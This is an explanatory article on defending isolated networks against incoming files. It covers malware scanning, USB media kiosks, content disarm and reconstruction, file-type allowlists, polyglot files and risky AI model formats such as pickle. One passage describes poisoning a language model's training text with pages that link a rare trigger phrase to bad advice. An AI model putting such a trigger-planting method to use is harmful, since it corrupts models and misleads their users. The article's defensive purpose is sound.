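# Malware scanning, content disarm and reconstruction, and media kiosks for files entering an isolated network

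## Why files are checked before they enter an isolated network

An isolated environment is a network or cluster of computers with no ordinary connection to outside networks. Armed forces keep classified plans on such networks, and some factories and power plants run their control equipment on them. Files still have to come in, by a few controlled routes, and any file can carry an attack. Malware scanning, media kiosks, and content disarm and reconstruction (CDR) are ways to check these files before they enter. A media kiosk is a dedicated station where staff plug in removable media, such as USB drives and discs, so that software can check the contents before they go further. CDR takes the permitted content out of a file and builds a new file from it, without judging whether the original was malicious.

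No isolated network is completely cut off, because work on it depends on material made outside, such as software updates, maps, reports and measurements. Newsweek's *Fake USB Sticks Spread China-Linked Virus in Japan's Army* (2026) reports that Japan's army runs open systems alongside a closed network for classified information, and that staff use USB sticks to carry outside data into the closed network when they need it. Justin Henkel, a former US Air Force information security specialist, told the technology site The Register in October 2026 that the Air Force had a similar routine for its missions over Afghanistan in the early 2000s. *Четырнадцать месяцев позора Пентагона после похода за флешками в соседний ларек* (Antipov, 2026) retells his account in Russian. Crews wrote flight data to a CD on an ordinary computer, took the disc to the closed network to finish their planning, and then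 carried it aboard the aircraft. USB sticks later replaced the CDs in the same routine, so a single stick moved between the ordinary computer, the closed network and the aircraft.

### What a file can do to the machine that opens it

A file sitting on a disk does nothing. The trouble starts when a program opens it, and it can start in several ways.

The most familiar is active content, meaning parts of a file that exist to run or to trigger actions, such as macros (small programs inside documents), scripts and launch commands. Ozaki (2026), in *Kimsuky Attacks Targeting Japanese Organizations in 2026*, described a typical example from October 2026. A hacking group sent emails with a link to a compressed archive, which held a Windows shortcut file with the icon of a PDF. Anyone who double-clicked the "PDF" ran a command that downloaded a script, which downloaded a second script. The second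 script opened a real PDF, so the victim saw the expected document, and set the first script to run at every start-up. No software malfunctioned, since shortcuts exist to launch things. Each stage needed the internet, so on an isolated network this chain would have stalled at the first download. Someone attacking an isolated network has to pack much more of the attack into whatever crosses the boundary.

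A file with no active content can still take over a machine by exploiting a mistake in the program that reads it. Every image viewer, PDF reader and word processor has at least one parser, the code that reads a file format and turns its bytes into structured data. Suppose the header of an image gives its size as 100 by 100 pixels, at three bytes per pixel, so the parser reserves 30,000 bytes of memory. If the file then supplies 60,000 bytes of pixel data and the parser doesn't check that they fit, it writes the surplus over whatever lies next in memory. A skilled attacker can choose the surplus bytes so that the program executes them as instructions, even if the user only views the picture. A parser flaw is a bug of this kind, which a crafted file can use to crash the program, leak its memory or run code.

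Parser flaws are worst when only the attacker knows about them. A zero-day is a flaw, or an attack using one, for which defenders do not yet have a fix or a signature (a pattern that identifies known malware). Isolated networks also receive software fixes by the same slow route as every other file, so a flaw fixed elsewhere last month may still be open inside.

Other files do damage by exhausting a computer's resources. For example, a decompression bomb is an archive that may be only a few kilobytes but can unpack into more data than the disk can hold, stalling or crashing the computer that tries to open it.

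The storage device itself can also be a threat. Trend Micro's *USBを悪用したサイバー攻撃を解説* (2026), an explainer from the security company's Japanese arm, distinguishes "USB viruses" from "BadUSB". A USB virus is a malicious file on an ordinary drive. In a BadUSB attack, an attacker has reprogrammed the drive's controller chip so that the computer recognizes the drive as another device, such as a keyboard, which then types commands. Scanning the drive's files does not detect this attack, because it isn't in the files.

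All four of these dangers come from how a machine handles a file or a device. A fifth comes from what the file means, and the checks on an import path do very little about it. For example, someone could plant a few hundred pages that pair a rare phrase with bad advice in a collection of plain text meant for training a language model. The pages would contain no code to execute, no malformed data to exploit a parser, and nothing that matches an antivirus signature. CDR would copy the words unchanged into a new file. A model trained on the text may then learn to give the bad advice whenever the phrase comes up. A dosage table with one wrong figure could pass the same checks and harm a patient. Catching such content takes knowledge of the subject and of where the data came from.

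### Two infections of closed military networks

In June 2026 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported, based on internal documents, that the Ground Self-Defense Force had used infected USB drives on sensitive systems for nearly a year (summarised in English in Cluley, 2026, *USB drives carrying China-linked malware infected Japanese military networks*). The drives reached the force in March 2024, during relief work after an earthquake. In February 2025 staff at the Middle Army headquarters in Itami, near Osaka, noticed that a computer was running slowly. Investigators then tested eight drives and found the same malware on six. People had plugged the infected drives into more than 50 computers, nearly half of which handled classified data, including troop movements.

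The force's rules required staff to scan external drives on receipt and again during use, as Newsweek noted. On 15 September 2026, the force published its findings on the infected USB stick, which 三村 (2026) reported for a Japanese security trade site in *陸自、マルウェア感染USBは隊員の持ち込みと判明*. Personnel at the headquarters had broken the rules by bringing in the stick, which had not come through official purchasing, and the headquarters had then entered it in its equipment register anyway. Nobody ran the virus check that the rules required without exception. The investigation could not establish where the stick came from. Nobody involved knew about the infection, according to the regional newspaper 埼玉新聞's *感染ＵＳＢ、陸自隊員が持ち込み*.

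How much harm it did is less clear. The defence ministry described the malware as an old type that only copied itself, and said it had found no theft of information and no spread to the connected systems. According to Nikkei's documents, the code matched a strain that an American security firm had linked to a Chinese hacking group, a link the ministry has not confirmed. In either case, an antivirus scan would probably have caught the malware if anyone had run one, because scans are good at finding malware that is old or that a security firm has already documented.

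Infected drives are also not that rare. After the army story broke, the government prepared a survey of USB use in municipalities across the country (Nakanishi, 2026, *Japan launches nationwide USB security review after military malware incident*). Mie prefecture checked 12,357 of its own drives and found malware on 47, or about 0.4% (三村, 2026, *三重県、USBメモリ1万2,357個の調査を完了*). All of the malware was old and inactive, and the prefecture found no damage (林, 2026, *三重県、庁内のUSBメモリ47個からマルウェア検知*). If the same rate held elsewhere, and each drive were an independent draw, a site would have even odds of meeting at least one infected drive after taking in about 180. A busy import desk could take in that many in a few months, though one prefecture's offices are a shaky basis for a general rate.

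An older and more serious breach began in 2008, when someone put an infected flash drive into a US military laptop at a base in the Middle East. Lynn, then deputy defense secretary, made the incident public in *Defending a New Domain* (2010). By this account, a foreign intelligence agency had put the code on the drive, and it copied itself onto a US Central Command network and spread unnoticed through classified and unclassified systems. The Pentagon's news service later reported, in *Lynn: Cyberwarfare Extends Scope of Conflict*, that the person was using the drive to transfer data from the unclassified network to the classified one. Before the breach, Lynn said, the department had not believed that anyone could get into its classified networks.

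The malware, Agent.BTZ, was an unsophisticated worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. It belonged to a family named SillyFDC, which spreads between computers on removable drives. Brookings' *Insiders doubt 2008 Pentagon hack was foreign spy attack* says it relied on the Windows "autorun" feature, which started any program on a drive as soon as somebody plugged the drive in. The security firm Symantec had rated the family a very low risk in 2007. Agent.BTZ itself had been spreading among civilian computers for months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon computer networks attacked*, though it was unclear whether the military had caught the same version. The Brookings article uses this evidence to question whether spies were behind the infection. The answer makes little difference to file checking, because the worm could spread just as far whether it arrived by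 accident or was planted.

In *Lynn: Cyberspace is the New Domain of Warfare*, Lynn said the department had learned it could not rely on the firewalls and software patches it had in place. A firewall inspects traffic on a network connection, so it doesn't check files carried in on a USB stick. There had also been little control over where the sticks came from. Henkel recalled that in the early 2000s it was easier to buy equipment from a local seller than to have it shipped from the United States, so staff bought USB drives by the batch in Kabul and other cities. Henkel warned commanders about this at the time, without effect. These are memories of habits some years before 2008, and they don't trace the Agent.BTZ drive to any particular shop. An undated notice from AFCENT, the Air Force command for the region, sets tighter rules, requiring users to get a waiver for an external hard drive and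 to scan CDs and DVDs for viruses before moving files with them.

The clean-up took about 14 months, and the Pentagon banned USB drives from November 2008 to February 2010. The ban was hard on units in places with poor connections, which, as Antipov points out, had in effect used the drives as their network. The Pentagon then allowed the drives again under conditions.

A check at the boundary did not raise the alarm in either case. In Japan, a slow computer did. *Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response* (Nakashima, 2011) reported that the alarm in the United States came from a signal deep inside the classified network, where the worm was trying to contact its creator.

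### Refuse, detect or replace

A site that wants to do better can respond to an incoming file in three ways, and most sites combine them.

A site can refuse the file, usually by using an allowlist of the only file types that may enter. This requires no knowledge of the attack. A site that never admits Windows shortcuts does not need to work out which ones are malicious, and this rule would have stopped the fake PDF from October 2026. Refusal also keeps out all the useful material in the excluded formats. The Pentagon's ban shows how much an organisation can lose this way and how long it will tolerate the loss.

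A check can look for known threats and let the file through unchanged if it finds none. Antivirus scanning is the main example. People like it because they get exactly the file they asked for, and it is reasonable protection against worms like the Japanese and American ones. But a clean result means only that the scanner recognised nothing harmful, so an attack that uses a zero-day can pass. Scanners can also flag harmless files, and somebody has to sort out these false alarms.

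Content disarm and reconstruction (CDR) replaces the file with a copy that contains only its permitted content. The original stays outside the network, so nobody has to decide whether it is dangerous. In principle, this works even against attacks that no one has seen before. But CDR changes the file, so a spreadsheet may lose the macros that made it useful. It doesn't help with programs, because they need their executable code to work.

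*Content Filtering*, in the research organisation MITRE's D3FEND catalogue of defensive techniques, breaks much of this process into finer steps. Some support refusal, such as checking the "magic" bytes at the start of a file that mark its format, or quarantining content that breaks policy. Others alter the file. "Content excision" removes specific parts that might be malicious, while "content rebuild" rewrites the file according to the format's specification, dropping any component the document doesn't refer to. Excision requires a list of what is dangerous, which can grow whenever attackers find something new, whereas rebuilding requires a list of what is allowed, which new attacks don't change.

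### The import path

An import path is the whole sequence of machines, checks and people that a file passes on its way into the isolated environment. Sites arrange theirs differently, and some run the same check twice, but a fairly complete one goes like this:

1. Someone inside asks for the file, and a record notes what it is, who supplied it and why the work needs it.
2. Staff take the drive or disc to a media kiosk, which reads the files off it. The drive itself goes no further.
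3. Software works out the real format of each file, whatever its name or icon suggests, and refuses anything that is not on the allowlist.
4. Software unpacks archives, within limits on size, depth and time, and sends every file it finds inside back to step 3.
5. Several antivirus programs, or engines, scan each file.
6. CDR rebuilds the documents and images. Files that it cannot rebuild, such as programs, need some other assurance, for instance a digital signature from the supplier.
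7. A controlled transfer carries the approved files across the boundary, on clean media or over a one-way link, and a log keeps the results of every check.

The path should fail closed at every step, which means that it treats any file it could not fully check as not approved. An encrypted archive that no engine can read stays outside, and so does a document that crashed the scanner. The Japanese drive did not test any of these safeguards because it skipped the first two steps. The army's remedies also address those steps. Units must now record in a ledger where each USB drive came from and check it for malware every time they use it.

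## Receiving USB drives and disks at a scanning kiosk

The media kiosk should be the only machine on the import path that touches a drive from outside. It is usually a small computer with a touchscreen and a few ports, and it copies files off a drive without trusting the drive. ANSSI's *Profil de fonctionnalités et de sécurité* (2020), a specification from the French cybersecurity agency, sets out what a kiosk must do for networks that hold no classified data. It assumes that the kiosk may stand in an unlocked room, that an attacker may get a rigged device into any of its ports, and that the same attacker can buy an identical kiosk and look for flaws in it.

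### Letting a drive connect

The procedure starts with a record of who brought the drive, where it came from and what should be on it. NIST's *Reducing the Cybersecurity Risks of Portable Storage Media in OT Environments* (2025), a two-page guide from the US standards institute for sites that run industrial equipment, advises organisations to buy and label their own drives, keep an inventory, and treat drives from anyone else as untrusted. It also recommends logging the user, the system, the time and the drive's serial number. These records help to trace an infection, but they don't make a drive safe. The Japanese headquarters, for example, had its infected stick in the equipment register. A rigged drive can also report any serial number, because the number comes from the drive itself.

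A USB device also reports its own type to the computer, and BadUSB exploits this. Besides the memory chip that stores files, a USB stick has a controller chip that runs its own small program, called firmware. When someone plugs the stick in, the controller sends the computer a description that includes a device class, such as mass storage, keyboard or network card. The operating system loads a driver for that class and cannot detect that the "keyboard" looks like a USB stick.

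The research company SRLabs showed in 2014 that an attacker can rewrite the firmware on very common controller chips, including those in USB sticks. A reprogrammed stick can pose as a keyboard and type commands. SRLabs' *USB peripherals can turn against their users* explains that these commands run with the rights of whoever is logged in, so they can install malware. The stick can also pose as a network card and redirect the computer's traffic. Instead of rewriting a stick, an attacker can use a development board. Desclaux and Syoën (2022), in *SASUSB*, a paper on a kiosk they built at France's atomic energy commission, put the price of a suitable board at around $10. They add that one device can present several USB classes at once, so the user may see a normal folder of files while a hidden keyboard types in the background.

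File scanning misses all this because a scanner can read the memory chip only through the controller, and the controller's firmware determines what data it returns. SRLabs found that malware scanners cannot access the firmware. Even if they could, there is no trusted copy to compare it with, as Schneier (2014) pointed out in *The Fundamental Insecurity of USB*. Wiping the drive doesn't remove malicious firmware either. *Regain Some Trust In Unknown USB Drives* (Cockfield, 2026) describes a device that erases the first and last 34 sectors of any stick, which stops files from loading but leaves the firmware unchanged. CDs and DVDs avoid the problem because a disc has no controller chip of its own.

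A kiosk can limit which devices may connect. ANSSI requires it to accept drives only as mass storage and to have all unused ports physically inaccessible. If a stick identifies itself as a keyboard, the kiosk loads no driver for it, so its keystrokes have no effect. This protects the kiosk but doesn't show that the stick is safe. Computers differ slightly in how they communicate with USB devices, and Desclaux and Syoën point out that a rigged stick can use those differences to recognise a kiosk. It could act as plain storage there and as a keyboard on the next computer.

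### Reading the files once

The kiosk then mounts the drive in read-only mode, which makes its files available to software. This preserves the original as evidence and prevents ordinary software on the kiosk from writing to it. Some risk remains because the kiosk has to interpret the drive's partition table and file system before it can read any files. The code that does this usually runs with high privileges, and Desclaux and Syoën list several serious flaws in the Windows code for one common file system. A kiosk that supports fewer file systems exposes less code to attack.

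A drive can have several partitions, each with its own file system. The kiosk has to list them all, or it could inspect the first and miss malware on the second. ANSSI also requires the kiosk to show every file, including hidden ones, and to copy only those the user selects. Someone who needs one manual from a supplier's drive can then import it without the 400 other files.

The kiosk should copy the selected files to its own storage and check the copies, because a drive's controller can answer the same request differently each time. If the kiosk scans a file on the drive and then reads it again to transfer it, a rigged drive can supply a harmless file for the first read and malware for the second. Desclaux and Syoën's kiosk, SASUSB, reads each file only once. Desclaux and Syoën wanted kiosks cheap enough to place all over an organisation, and cheap machines cannot run several antivirus engines,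 so SASUSB sends the copies to a separate server for scanning.

The other checks on the import path then apply to the copies, and the kiosk has to block a file when any check cannot finish. If it treated files it could not scan as clean, an attacker could get malware through by password-protecting the file. ANSSI allows the user to type a protected file's password so that the kiosk can open it in a separate environment, and rules out the transfer otherwise.

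The French specification is less strict about time. It calls for a drive to be analysed in less than ten minutes, and an administrator can set the kiosk to either refuse the transfer or ask the user to approve it when time runs out. With the second setting, a user in a hurry can approve a transfer before the analysis has finished, so the kiosk does not fail closed. An attacker can trigger the approval request by making files slow to scan.

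### Passing files on, and keeping the rest

Approved files leave the kiosk in one of two ways. The kiosk can write them to a second drive that belongs to the site and never leaves it. ANSSI requires the kiosk to format this drive before writing and forbids using the same drive for input and output. The input and output ports must also have separate controllers, so that an attacker who takes over one doesn't also control the other. The user carries the second drive to a designated computer, which checks that the drive belongs to the site and that the kiosk has processed it. Alternatively, the kiosk can send the files to a transfer server, where people inside the isolated environment collect them, so no drive enters it.

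Every transfer should leave a log entry. ASD's *Guidelines for data transfers* (2026), part of the Australian government's security manual, says the entry should ideally record who authorised the transfer, what moved, from where to where, when, why and how. The manual also requires staff to verify the logs at least monthly, checking all of them for secret and top-secret systems and some of them for other systems.

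ASD requires sites to quarantine any data that fails a check until someone has reviewed it and decided whether to release it. SASUSB drops the infected files and passes on the clean ones from the same drive. ANSSI's rule is stricter and lets nothing from the drive through if one file proves harmful or its analysis fails. The strict rule makes sense when the drive comes from a stranger, since someone who planted one malicious file may have planted another that the engines missed. But one false alarm can then hold up a whole delivery.

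### PandoraBox

PandoraBox is a free, open-source kiosk, so anyone can check how it works. Administrators installed the older *Pandora-box* as a program on an Ubuntu server. In October 2026, *PandoraBox* (didierb, 2026) announced a complete rewrite that comes as a ready-made system image for a refurbished office PC with a seven-inch touchscreen. The project intends it for places like hospitals, factories and government offices.

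When a user plugs in a USB stick, the kiosk mounts it read-only and scans every file on every partition with several detection tools. It lists the dangerous files on the screen and copies them into its own quarantine. The kiosk deletes them from the stick when the user touches the screen.

The kiosk is designed on the assumption that some USB stick will eventually carry an attack on it. At start-up, the PC runs only a system image signed with the project's key, which replaces the Microsoft keys that PCs normally trust. The system partition is read-only, and the kernel, the core of the operating system, checks each part of the partition for changes as that part loads. Malware that took over the kiosk during a scan therefore could not survive a restart by altering system files. The tool USBGuard allows only mass-storage devices to connect, and the image contains no drivers for USB network adapters,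 Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. The image also has no user accounts, login program or boot menu. Each detection tool runs in its own sandbox.

By default the kiosk works offline, so new malware signatures arrive on a special USB stick. The project digitally signs each set, and the kiosk verifies that digital signature at every start and scans nothing without a valid set. It also refuses any set older than the one it has. Otherwise an attacker could load a genuine set from two years ago, and the kiosk would stop recognising malware added since then. ANSSI has the same rule for antivirus databases and all other software on a kiosk.

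PandoraBox never reports a file as safe if it could not analyse the whole file, whether because of a password, the file's size or an error in one of the tools. If it can't read a partition, for instance because the partition is encrypted, it marks the whole stick as "not verified".

The developers acknowledge an important limitation: they currently sign the images and signature sets only with development keys, generated on the same machine that builds the image. They have not yet decided on release keys or how to store them. All of the start-up protections depend on these keys. Anyone who broke into the build machine could sign an altered image, or a signature set without the entries that would detect their malware, and a kiosk that trusts those keys would accept it. Until that changes, a cautious site could build the image itself, on a machine that it guards as closely as the kiosk.

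### Cleaning the old drive or filling a new one

PandoraBox returns the same USB stick that the user brought. This is convenient because nobody needs a second drive and the files stay where their owner expects them, but ANSSI rules it out. Desclaux and Syoën explain that a rigged stick can show clean files to the kiosk and infected ones to the next computer. Deleting malware from such a stick achieves little, since its firmware controls which files a computer sees. The fail-closed rule is also weaker here, because users keep sticks marked "not verified" and only their own discipline stops them from plugging those sticks into another computer.

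When a kiosk copies files from one drive to another, a file that fails a check never reaches the drive that goes inside. The free kiosk CIRCLean, from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, has worked this way since 2014. It runs on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, and copies files in converted form from the untrusted stick to a trusted one. Its most recent ready-made image dates from January 2020, so a site would now have to update the software itself. Copying is clearly better than cleaning the original stick for an isolated environment. Cleaning makes more sense in an ordinary office, where the likely threat is an old worm on an otherwise harmless stick.

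Commercial kiosks offer both arrangements. The security company OPSWAT, in OPSWAT's *MetaDefender Kiosk Tower 5*, describes three ways to deploy its product:

- The kiosk stands alone, and staff must take every drive to it before the drive enters a secure area.
- The kiosk sends files to a transfer server once a supervisor approves them, optionally through a data diode, a device that lets data flow in only one direction. No drives enter the secure network.
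- Drives may enter, but software on the computers inside, or a separate box called a media firewall, blocks any drive that the kiosk has not scanned.

*Cyber Security Kiosk*, a page from OPSWAT's competitor Sasa Software, describes a similar range of options, with output to the network or to other drives and an optional data diode. The company says its kiosk isolates rogue devices like BadUSB sticks and returns to a clean state after each scan, and it lists the kiosk at $8,500 a year. These are the vendors' own descriptions, which independent certification may or may not support. Of OPSWAT's three arrangements, the transfer server gives a rigged drive the fewest opportunities to do harm, because the drive is never plugged into a computer inside the isolated network.

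### Who runs it, and how old its signatures may be

A site also has to decide whether to staff the kiosk. An unattended kiosk is available at any hour, for example when a technician needs a file at night to restart a production line. PandoraBox suits unattended use because it needs no login and has only one thing to touch. An attendant costs more and works only office hours, but can register the drive properly, ask why the file is needed and, most importantly, keep the drive if a check fails. As a compromise, people can scan drives themselves and a supervisor can release the files later, as in OPSWAT's second arrangement.

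Signatures are harder to keep current on an offline kiosk. If a courier brings a new set every Monday morning that covers malware known up to the previous Friday, the signatures are three days old on Monday afternoon and ten days old just before the next delivery. NIST asks for updated detection software, and ANSSI assumes that the kiosk has the latest databases, but neither gives a maximum age in days.

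The right limit on signature age depends on the threat. Signatures several months old would probably still have caught the worms in Japan and at the Pentagon, which were of known types, but ten days is too long for malware released last week. A site can narrow the gap by holding non-urgent files until the next signature set arrives and rescanning them. It can also put the kiosk online, since the kiosk stands outside the isolated environment. The online version of PandoraBox has a firewall that allows outbound traffic only for updates, log exports and clock synchronisation. This keeps signatures current, but it gives a network connection to a machine that handles hostile drives all day.

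### How kiosks fail

The simplest failure is that people bypass the kiosk. *Managing Data Flow in Highly Secure, Isolated Environments*, by the British consultancy Logiq, describes how this happens when a delivery is late, a deadline is close, and a trusted colleague knows a quick way to move a file. With repetition, the shortcut becomes an unofficial route with no checks. A written rule didn't prevent this in the Japanese army. Blocking the other ports works better, and NIST suggests using software, port locks or even epoxy glue. People are also more likely to avoid a kiosk that takes an hour, which is a good reason for ANSSI's ten-minute target.

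A drive's contents can also change between the kiosk and the isolated network. Someone may stop at a desk to add one more file, and that desk's computer may be infected. Several products use digital signatures to detect such changes. According to OPSWAT's *MetaDefender Kiosk Series*, the kiosk signs what it has scanned, and software on Windows computers blocks any drive without that signature. The open-source kiosk described in Keysas' *USB virus cleaning station* stores a signature for each file it has verified, and staff must also sign the output drives before use. Signatures work well unless the drive is rigged to return different data on a second read. To guard against that, the receiving computer must also copy the file first, then verify and open that copy.

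The worst failure is an infected kiosk, because every drive on the site passes through it. Desclaux and Syoën examined two unnamed commercial kiosks and found ways to take over both completely.

The first, a one-drive kiosk, was trivial to break into. It accepted keyboards and did not lock its boot menu, so anyone with a keyboard, or a BadUSB stick emulating one, could gain administrator rights. It could be connected to the company network, and it didn't scan very large files. It also checked the digital signature on its own updates directly on the USB stick, which left it vulnerable to the double-read trick. PandoraBox has no boot menu and doesn't accept keyboards, which prevents the easiest of these attacks.

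The second kiosk's design looked much better, but an attacker could take it over just by plugging in a prepared USB stick. The kiosk used two drives and several antivirus engines, and it split the work between two virtual machines, one for reading the incoming drive and the other for analysing files and writing them out. When it listed the files on a drive, it passed their names to a command line, so a file with a carefully chosen name could run commands on the first machine. From there, the attacker could exploit a memory error in the code that received file names to take control of the second.

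An infected kiosk can put malware on every output drive. It may also be able to rewrite the firmware of sticks plugged into it, since SRLabs found that BadUSB infections can spread from a computer to other USB devices. CIRCL, the centre behind CIRCLean, says that in the worst case an attack compromises only the kiosk and not the computer that reads the trusted stick. That seems too optimistic, because the kiosk writes the files on that stick. ANSSI requires the scanning environment to be reset after every analysis, which limits how long an infection can last, and SASUSB likewise restarts all its processes between transfers. NIST advises scanning media both before and after use, which gives a site a second chance to detect malware if the second scan runs on a different machine.

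## Deciding which file types may enter

After the kiosk copies the files off a drive, software compares each one with the site's file-type allowlist to decide whether it may go further. The alternative is a denylist, which lists the dangerous formats and admits everything else. OWASP's *C5* (2018), guidance for web developers from a nonprofit security group, illustrates how denylists fail with a filter that blocks a script tag in capitals but misses the same tag in lower case. An allowlist fails by refusing harmless files that nobody thought to list. Users complain about those refusals within the day, whereas a gap in a denylist can go unnoticed until an attacker uses it.

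The list of permitted file types should start from the work people do. For each kind of material they need, such as manuals, measurements or trained models, the site picks one or two formats, preferably simple ones, and records which program inside the network will open them. Every extra format means another parser inside the network for attackers to target and staff to keep patched. When people ask for exceptions, they often need only the file's contents, which staff can convert outside the boundary to a format already on the list.

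### Four depths of checking

An entry such as "PNG images" needs a test for whether a file is a PNG image. The simplest test checks the file extension, the ending of the name. This is useful because Windows uses the extension to choose which program opens a file. But anyone can rename a file, and many programs use its contents, not its extension, to determine how to read it.

A better test reads the first few bytes. Most binary formats start with a fixed signature. Every PNG image begins with the same eight bytes, and a PDF normally begins with "%PDF". A signature check catches a Windows program that someone has renamed "survey.png", but it doesn't examine the rest of the file, so an attacker can put the right eight bytes in front of almost anything. It also can't distinguish formats that share a container, such as modern Word documents, Java programs and most PyTorch models, which are all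 ZIP archives and begin with the same bytes. Scripts have no signature. Koch, Dixon and colleagues (2024) found in *Where the Polyglots Are* that the widely used format detector *file* labelled PowerShell and JavaScript programs simply as text.

Full structural validation means reading the whole file against the format's specification. For a PNG image, a validator checks that each block matches its declared length and checksum, that the blocks come in a permitted order, that the pixel data exactly fills the declared dimensions, and that nothing follows the last block. These checks would catch an image that uses surplus pixel data to exploit a parser flaw. Bratus, in *Best Practices for Secure Data Intake*, a guide from the US defence research agency DARPA, advises developers to generate this code automatically from a model of the format, because the fields depend on one another in complicated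 ways and it is easy to miss a check when writing them all by hand. Smooks (2021), an open-source data-processing project, describes a filter for NITF, an image format common in national security systems. The filter unpacks each file, verifies it and repacks it before sending it on, and sets failures aside for a person to examine.

Validation misses dangerous content that the specification permits, such as a malicious macro in a valid document. It also rejects some harmless files, because many ordinary programs write slightly malformed ones.

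The strictest test admits only a safe subset of the format, such as PDFs without scripts, launch commands or attachments. DARPA's *Safe Documents* programme set out to find simpler subsets of existing formats that keep their essential functions. It also planned tools for building verified parsers for these subsets and for translating existing files into them. An article from USENIX (2017), a computing association, attributes safety to keeping both the format and the code that checks it simple. It recommends placing records one after another, so that a program can judge each one separately, rather than nesting them. Sites can also convert files into a safe subset. GCSB's *Data Import and Export*, part of the New Zealand government's security manual, notes that converting data from one format to another can destroy most malicious active content.

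Even a file that stays within a format's safe subset can trigger a bug in the program that reads it, or contain false information. Users also lose whatever features the subset leaves out. A site therefore has to choose how thoroughly to check each format. Checking that every byte belongs to a valid character may be enough for plain text, but any PDF check that doesn't enforce a safe subset lets active content through.

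### Files that are valid in two formats

A polyglot file is valid in two or more formats at once. This is possible because formats differ in where a program starts reading and what it ignores. An image viewer reads a JPEG photo from the first byte and stops at a marker that ends the image. An archive program starts near the end of a ZIP file, where it looks for a table listing the contents. If someone appends a ZIP archive to a photo, the viewer shows the photo, the archive program opens the archive, and neither reports an error. The second file can also sit in a comment field or in padding that programs skip when reading the first format.

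Some file-reading programs make it especially easy to hide one format inside another. Windows has a program for running HTML applications (HTA), which are small desktop programs built from web code. Koch and colleagues point out that this program skips everything it does not understand, so attackers can hide HTA code in many other formats. Developers often make file-reading programs lenient on purpose, so that old or damaged files still open.

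Koch and colleagues retell a 2012 example of an attack that runs no malicious code. An attacker sends a victim a PDF that authorises a bank transfer. The file is also a valid TIFF image that shows a much larger sum. The victim reads the PDF, signs the file digitally and sends it back. The attacker then changes only the extension, so the bank's computer opens the file as an image. The signature is still valid because the file's contents have not changed.

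For *On the Abuse and Detection of Polyglot Files* (2025), Koch and colleagues searched public reports of attacks between November 2022 and January 2023 and found 15 attack chains that used polyglots, along with 30 sample files. Images were the most common disguise. In one chain, the banking malware IcedID arrived with a Windows help file that was also an HTA program. The victim saw a harmless help window while the same file, opened a second time as HTA, started the malware.

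An attack linked to the North Korean group Lazarus began with a Word macro that converted a PNG image to BMP. The conversion decompressed the image data, which exposed a hidden HTA program that the macro then ran. Converting a file therefore does not always remove an attack, especially if the conversion preserves every pixel. But this attack needed a macro already running on the victim's machine, so a site that refuses files with macros would have stopped it.

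Malware scanners can miss polyglots because they often identify a file's format first and then run only the checks for that format. Koch and colleagues cite an earlier test in which four commercial products detected none of 199 malicious files that were both JPEG photos and Java programs. They suspect the products identified the files as photos and never examined the Java part.

To test format detectors, the team built a large collection of harmless polyglots using the combinations they had seen in real attacks. They scored each detector by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged files that are polyglots) with recall (the share of polyglots that are flagged). The best of the existing tools scored 93.32% at detecting polyglots and 83.74% at naming every format in a file. Their detection errors were mostly missed polyglots. The team's own detector, PolyConv, a neural network that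 reads raw bytes, scored 99.20% and 99.47% on the same two tasks.

The detection scores are less impressive than they look, because the test set held 213,109 polyglots and only 9,975 ordinary files. On that mix, a program that labelled every file a polyglot would score about 97.7%, higher than any of the existing tools. Almost all files on a real import path are ordinary, so the false-alarm rate matters much more there. If a detector flagged just 1% of ordinary files, a delivery of 100,000 images would produce 1,000 false alarms. Koch and colleagues warn that PolyConv may not work on formats missing from its training data, and that an attacker could hide the second format beyond the part of a very large file that PolyConv reads.

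An allowlist checker only has to establish that a file is one permitted format and contains nothing else, so it doesn't need to recognise every polyglot. A strict PNG validator rejects files with any bytes after the final block, and a safe subset of the format can exclude comment fields. Rebuilding the image also works. In a test, ImSan, the study's image rebuilder, disarmed all 392 image polyglots. The checker should then set the file extension itself, so that the computer inside the isolated network opens the file in the format the checker verified.

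### What AI file formats can make a reader do

A training cluster mostly takes in datasets and models. Their formats differ greatly in what they can make a reader do.

Plain text can do the least harm because a program that reads it only has to store characters. JSON, a text format for named fields and lists, is nearly as limited, but very deep nesting can crash some parsers, and parsers may handle repeated names differently. If a record has two fields called "text", a filter could read only the first and approve it as harmless, while the training program uses only the second. A checker can prevent this by refusing records with repeated names.

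Parquet is a compressed format for large tables, and many public datasets use it. A Parquet file holds values and a description of the columns, but parsing it is far more complex than reading text. A column can contain arbitrary bytes, including whole files in other formats, and the specification has a field that allows a column's data to be stored in a different file. Software that reads Parquet can add further risks. Apache Arrow's Python library, for example, used pickle to restore some custom column types, which let a crafted Parquet file run code until the project fixed the flaw in November 2023.

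Images hold pixels and metadata, and the main danger comes from flaws in the code that decodes them. HDF5, a format for large numerical arrays, can also refer to data in other files, so opening one file can make the software open another. Safetensors, a format for model weights, holds only named arrays of numbers.

A pickle file can make the program that loads it call functions, and some datasets come with loader code, which is a program. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes data-based formats, which restrict a file to a fixed layout of values, from code-based formats, which hold instructions for building objects.

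### Why loading a pickle can run code

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects, and the machine-learning library PyTorch has long used it for models. A pickle file is a list of instructions that the loader follows in order:

1. One instruction gives the names of a module and a function. The loader imports the module and places the function on a stack, a temporary pile of items.
2. Further instructions place the function's arguments on the stack.
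3. Another instruction takes the function and its arguments off the stack, calls the function, and puts the result back.
4. At the stop instruction, the loader returns the item on top of the stack as the finished object.

In a legitimate model, the function that the loader calls might rebuild an array of weights. An attacker can instead name a function that runs an operating-system command, which then runs during loading, before anyone has used the model. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li et al., 2025) lists what researchers have found in malicious models online, including code that steals credentials or gives an attacker remote control. Remote control needs an outside connection, which an isolated environment lacks. But the code would still run with the rights of whoever loaded the model, so it could alter other models or delete data.

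Pickle is becoming less common but is still in use. Kellas and colleagues found that in March 2025, about 44.9% of popular repositories on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models and datasets, contained a pickle. Qin and colleagues found pickles in only 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The studies used different methods, and the second covered only new repositories, but the gap suggests that newer models rely on pickle much less.

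### What pickle scanners look for and miss

A pickle scanner reads a file's instructions without running them and checks the functions the file would import against a list. ModelScan uses a denylist of dangerous functions, Fickling uses an allowlist of safe ones, and PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, uses both.

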